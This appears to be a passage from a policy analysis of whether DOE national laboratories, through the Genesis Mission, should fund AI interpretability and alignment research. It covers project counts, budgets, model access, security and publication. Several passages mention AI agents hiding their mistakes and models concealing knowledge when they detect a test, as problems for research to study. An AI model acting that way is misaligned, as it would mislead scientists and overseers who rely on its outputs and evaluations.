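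| Subject of the title | Projects | Led by a DOE laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretable AI | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness, security or assurance of AI-based work | 10 | 1 |
| Borderline | 7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 260 | 86 |

The project on interpretable AI, at Auburn University, is about predicting when lattice-like structures will fail from fatigue. The projects on robustness, security or assurance include work on defending AI models that manage batteries and power grids, and work at North Carolina State University on protecting scientific AI agents from attack. The only one led by a laboratory is Argonne's SPOTTER-AI, which is meant to trace threats in Genesis workflows to their source.

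The borderline group includes physics code with verified correctness, "safe AI" for grid operations, and a Purdue University project on the provenance of scientific foundation models. If the Purdue project traces a model's answers back to its training data, as its title suggests, it could be more useful for interpretability than the project with "interpretable" in its name.

Titles are an imperfect guide, since a project on AI agents for fusion might include careful work on when to trust the agents. The small number of laboratory-led projects among these ten is also weak evidence that the laboratories lack interest. They lead 87 of all 278 projects (31 percent), so if they were equally likely to lead a project on any subject, there would be about a 13 percent chance that they would lead at most one of the ten. It is harder to dismiss the fact that none of the 278 titles mentions alignment.

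In October the department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and six small ones, bringing its first-year count to 297. The larger ones described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a digital twin of a fusion device, better models for designing enzymes, and microchips for extreme conditions. The 278 titles in the table are 94 percent of the 297 projects.

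NNSA is handling the security-focused challenges through a separate process, so it may be supporting assurance research that does not appear in these lists.

The most promising place in Genesis to start interpretability and alignment research is the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which Corley co-leads. The Department of Energy's slides list teams for "Safety and Security", "Model Evaluation" and "AI Self Improvement", but do not describe what the safety team does. The Department's *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for Genesis projects, begins with questions about who owns the data and whether a particular AI service is approved to receive it. This is sensible advice for scientists, but it does not address whether an agent does what its users intend.

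The department also has a practical reason to study that problem, because Genesis teams are building agents to plan experiments, write scientific code and operate accelerators. An agent that hid its mistakes could spoil results that many scientists rely on. DOE plans another competition in fiscal 2027 and expects to update the topics. Adding a focus area on the behaviour of scientific agents would be a small change to a call that already has 99 focus areas, and it would let a laboratory propose this research openly.

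### How long the money lasts

The Genesis awards are poorly suited to sustaining a new group. First-phase projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 and last nine months, with a decision on their future after about six months. Projects that DOE does not choose for a second phase will end, according to its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). Nine months may not be long enough to hire a researcher and get them a clearance, let alone build a programme.

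Second-phase awards are more useful, at an estimated $6 million to $15 million over three years, but funding for the later years depends on Congress. Selected applicants are not guaranteed the money, because the department can cancel negotiations.

The ten projects on robustness, security or assurance would together receive at most $7.5 million if they are all first-phase awards. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that the largest award in July was $60 million over three years for Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Prometheus aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one.

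A permanent group would not be especially expensive. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, or roughly $0.8 million to $1 million per member of technical staff. At that rate, a group of 15 would cost $13 million to $16 million a year. A laboratory might pay less because the laboratories already have much of the support staff and secure computing included in the estimate.

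That is about a third of what Pacific Northwest spent on LDRD in fiscal 2025, but less than a tenth of what Livermore spent. Livermore's managers could therefore afford to start such a group without asking headquarters. However, LDRD is better for starting research than for sustaining it, so an NNSA programme, the Office of Science or an outside customer would eventually have to take over the funding.

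Genesis may also take money from other research, including work that small groups depend on. In the July 2025 tax and spending law, Congress set aside $150 million for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry. But DOE announced more than $320 million in Genesis awards that December, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), and then offered another $293.76 million in the March call. At least $460 million of the combined total must come from other appropriations.

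The March call combines current and earlier money from six DOE offices, including those for electricity and nuclear energy. If the electricity office pays for an AI project on the grid, the totals don't show whether it would have funded that work anyway or is giving up something else. The difference matters for trustworthy AI because a seismologist or mathematician who loses an ordinary research grant may have to join a Genesis project on a different subject.

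### Access to capable models

Open-weight models are enough to start with, because the laboratories can study their internals without a company's permission. Argonne could also use AuroraGPT's training data and checkpoints to trace where an unwanted behaviour came from.

The main limitation is that the most concerning behaviours may be rare or absent in weaker models. A 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to plan a convincing deception, so a method that detects its attempts may fail on a frontier model. Researchers would have to replicate their most important results on the most capable models, and for the leading closed models they would need the companies' cooperation.

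Genesis gives laboratory staff some of this access. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) promises the chosen teams advanced models from industry partners and time on supercomputers. Companies in the Genesis consortium also plan to contribute "AI tokens", which are normally credits for sending prompts to a model and receiving answers. Interpretability researchers also need access to the numbers inside the model, which tokens do not provide.

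Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, so the weights are presumably on a machine that the laboratory controls. It is not publicly known whether the laboratory's staff may examine the models' activations. If they may, they can do interpretability research that almost no one outside the AI companies can do. If not, changing the agreement to allow it could help interpretability research more than a new supercomputer would.

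The laboratories have the computers for this research. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster of 128 to 512 of the latest graphics processors would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Oak Ridge's Photon tool has used several times as many at once on Frontier, although Frontier's are slower than the latest chips. But DOE expects demand for Genesis computing to exceed supply, and it allocates computing time separately from funding. An interpretability group would have to compete with fusion and climate simulations for both computing time and funding.

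### Security risks of working with AI companies

CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that partnerships between the laboratories and AI companies could expose both to theft. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but staff do much of the AI work on less restricted systems, where they prepare data, train models and collaborate through the cloud. An intruder searching those systems for a company's unreleased model might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

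In the CSIS analysis, Wentz also describes a risk of escalation. If foreign hackers broke into a shared system to steal model weights, US officials might mistake the theft for an attempt to spy on the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary commercial espionage. This could deter some attackers but would make any attack that occurred more dangerous.

Attackers may also avoid a well-protected laboratory and go after one of its partners. A hacking group linked to China has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data from other targets. Each university or company that joins a shared platform gives attackers another way in. Wentz recommends strict checks on who can use the platform and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

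These risks are a reason to separate kinds of interpretability research rather than avoid it. A group that studied open-weight models on an unclassified computer would add little for anyone to steal, since the weights are already public. The danger would be much greater if the group brought in a company's unreleased model and tested it with classified questions. The Federation of American Scientists recommends doing such work in an isolated facility built to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Because construction would take a long time, it recommends starting to plan the facility now and using DOE's classified computers in the meantime.

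Wentz also thinks the partnerships could improve security, since companies' models could help the laboratories find weaknesses in the nuclear stockpile or detect intruders. Interpretability could make these uses safer by helping staff judge when a model's warning deserves attention. The CSIS recommendations concentrate on cybersecurity and don't mention this use of interpretability.

### Freedom to publish

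Alignment research depends on others being able to test its results, as the history of broken defences against adversarial examples shows. The laboratories have a fairly good record on this, since they have published many of their methods and some of their code.

The rules for Genesis projects also favour openness to some extent. Teams must agree a plan for sharing data that covers how others can validate and replicate the results. DOE does not require project leaders to be US citizens, so a Genesis team could include foreign researchers who would not qualify for a cleared position at Pacific Northwest. However, DOE has drafted both "open" and "proprietary" data-rights terms, and a company would probably insist on the proprietary terms if the work involved its own model.

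A laboratory group could therefore publish almost everything if it used open models and harmless tasks, but a university could do the same work. The laboratories' advantages are secret knowledge and secure computers, and research that uses them is the hardest to publish. A practical compromise would be to develop methods in the open and keep secret only the results of applying them to sensitive models, so that outsiders could still check whether the methods worked.

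### Proposals for who should do the research

The Federation of American Scientists has published two relevant proposals, both by fellows in its AI safety policy programme. One, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, argues that understanding of models is falling behind their abilities. It cites company projections that reliable understanding of a model's internals could take 5 to 10 years, and forecasts of AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. Unless interpretability speeds up, the government may have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that do use them.

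The memo recommends funding basic research, making research agreements with companies and interpretability organizations, and favouring interpretable systems when agencies buy AI. Under the last recommendation, an agency's lack of understanding of a system would count against buying it. According to the memo, nobody can yet rank systems this way.

The memo's examples of agencies that could lead are the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. DOE is not among them, though a DOE laboratory could take part because the memo mentions agreements with federal "laboratories". The omission still suggests that the DOE laboratories are not an obvious place for this research, even to people who want the government to fund it.

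The White House made a similar choice in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from the Commerce centre and the National Science Foundation. DOE's role in that section was to help organize a hackathon where academics would test AI systems. The plan is administration policy but did not itself provide money.

The federation's other proposal would enlarge the Commerce centre. Its staff would evaluate dangerous capabilities, warn the president about emergencies, and study alignment, control and interpretability. Research and evaluation would take up 40 to 60 percent of the staff. The laboratories would mostly provide infrastructure, lending the centre classified facilities until it had its own and supplying extra computing for less sensitive work. Laboratory researchers could presumably join projects, but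 the plan does not make any laboratory responsible for one.

*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, is much more ambitious. It proposes that the government build secure data centres, possibly under DOE's AI office, and require companies to train their riskiest models there. The companies would have to work together on alignment, supervised by officials at DOE or another civilian agency. Outside scientists could study large models at other government data centres, which would also serve as a "jobs program" for mechanistic interpretability.

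The argument for the jobs programme is that interpretability takes a lot of labour, and that few researchers have both unrestricted access to large models and enough computing power to test them. One example is OpenAI's attempt to use GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received explanations that accounted for at least 80 percent of their behaviour. Companies also have little incentive to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to understand but work less well.

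The proposal's weakest part is its plan for the government to build more powerful models than companies can afford, so that researchers could see dangerous behaviour early. The estimated cost was several billion dollars, which might have put the government ahead in 2023 but probably would not now. Building such models could also create the danger that researchers were meant to study. The jobs programme doesn't depend on these larger models and could use existing ones. The foundation wanted established alignment organizations to help set the priorities or even run the project, which suggests that it valued DOE more for its authority and facilities than for its AI researchers.

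Of the proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give DOE the most power. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the bill in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. It would create an evaluation programme at DOE and bar companies from releasing the most advanced models unless they take part. The tests would cover both loss of control and misuse.

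Under the bill, DOE could demand a model's weights, code and training data, which would remove the main obstacle to studying closed models. But having to test every major release could leave the staff no time for research. If Congress wanted DOE to understand models as well as test them, it would have to set aside people and money for that work.

### The laboratories or someone else?

The best argument for the laboratories is that they could do some experiments that nobody else can. If the government wanted to know whether a model hides knowledge of nuclear weapons when it detects a test, researchers would need classified questions and answers, the model's weights, and a secure computer that can hold both. They could record the model's activations, suppress those that indicate it has detected a test, and see whether its answers improve.

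A university could not hold the classified material. A company's interpretability team would have the model weights, but most of its members would lack clearances, an obstacle that NNSA and Anthropic had to work around when they built their nuclear classifier. The Commerce centre could organize the experiment, but would probably need a DOE facility to run it. Livermore and Los Alamos do not sell AI models, and either could bring weapons scientists and machine-learning researchers together to work on the experiment.

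Most alignment problems can be studied without the laboratories' special resources. Researchers do not need a security clearance to study why training a model on insecure code makes it behave maliciously on other tasks, or whether a model recognizes an ordinary coding test. Universities can recruit from around the world and train students while they do the research. Nonprofits can change direction quickly and specialize in alignment without justifying it as part of a weapons or energy programme.

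Commerce's centre has the advantage of existing testing agreements with five leading AI developers, while the laboratories mostly take part through the centre's taskforce or separate partnerships. The UK institute also shows that a specialized public body can publish alignment research within a few years of its creation. The Commerce centre is a less secure home for this research than the UK example suggests, because its budget is small and it has lost two directors, but more money and a clear mandate could fix much of that.

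DOE also has a conflict of interest, because it is promoting what it now calls "Super Intelligence" for science and wants results quickly. A laboratory group that found a serious fault in a Genesis agent might have to report it to officials whose programme depended on that agent. AI companies have a stronger conflict of this kind, since they earn money from their models. A university or an independent nonprofit could more easily publish such a finding.

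The case for universities and nonprofits is therefore stronger for general alignment research, and a large Commerce centre could support them. The case for the laboratories is stronger where research needs classified knowledge, secure access to model weights or very large computers. To do that work well, the laboratories would still need people who practise interpretability year-round, because staff cannot learn it during a few classified tests a year.

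A joint team could provide that practice. For example, Pacific Northwest's mathematicians could work with a university to develop methods on open models, then apply them to restricted models at a laboratory with the right facilities. Genesis requires first-phase teams to include partners from at least two of three groups: laboratories or their research facilities, companies, and universities or nonprofits. The same structure would suit interpretability research, which DOE could add to its next call.
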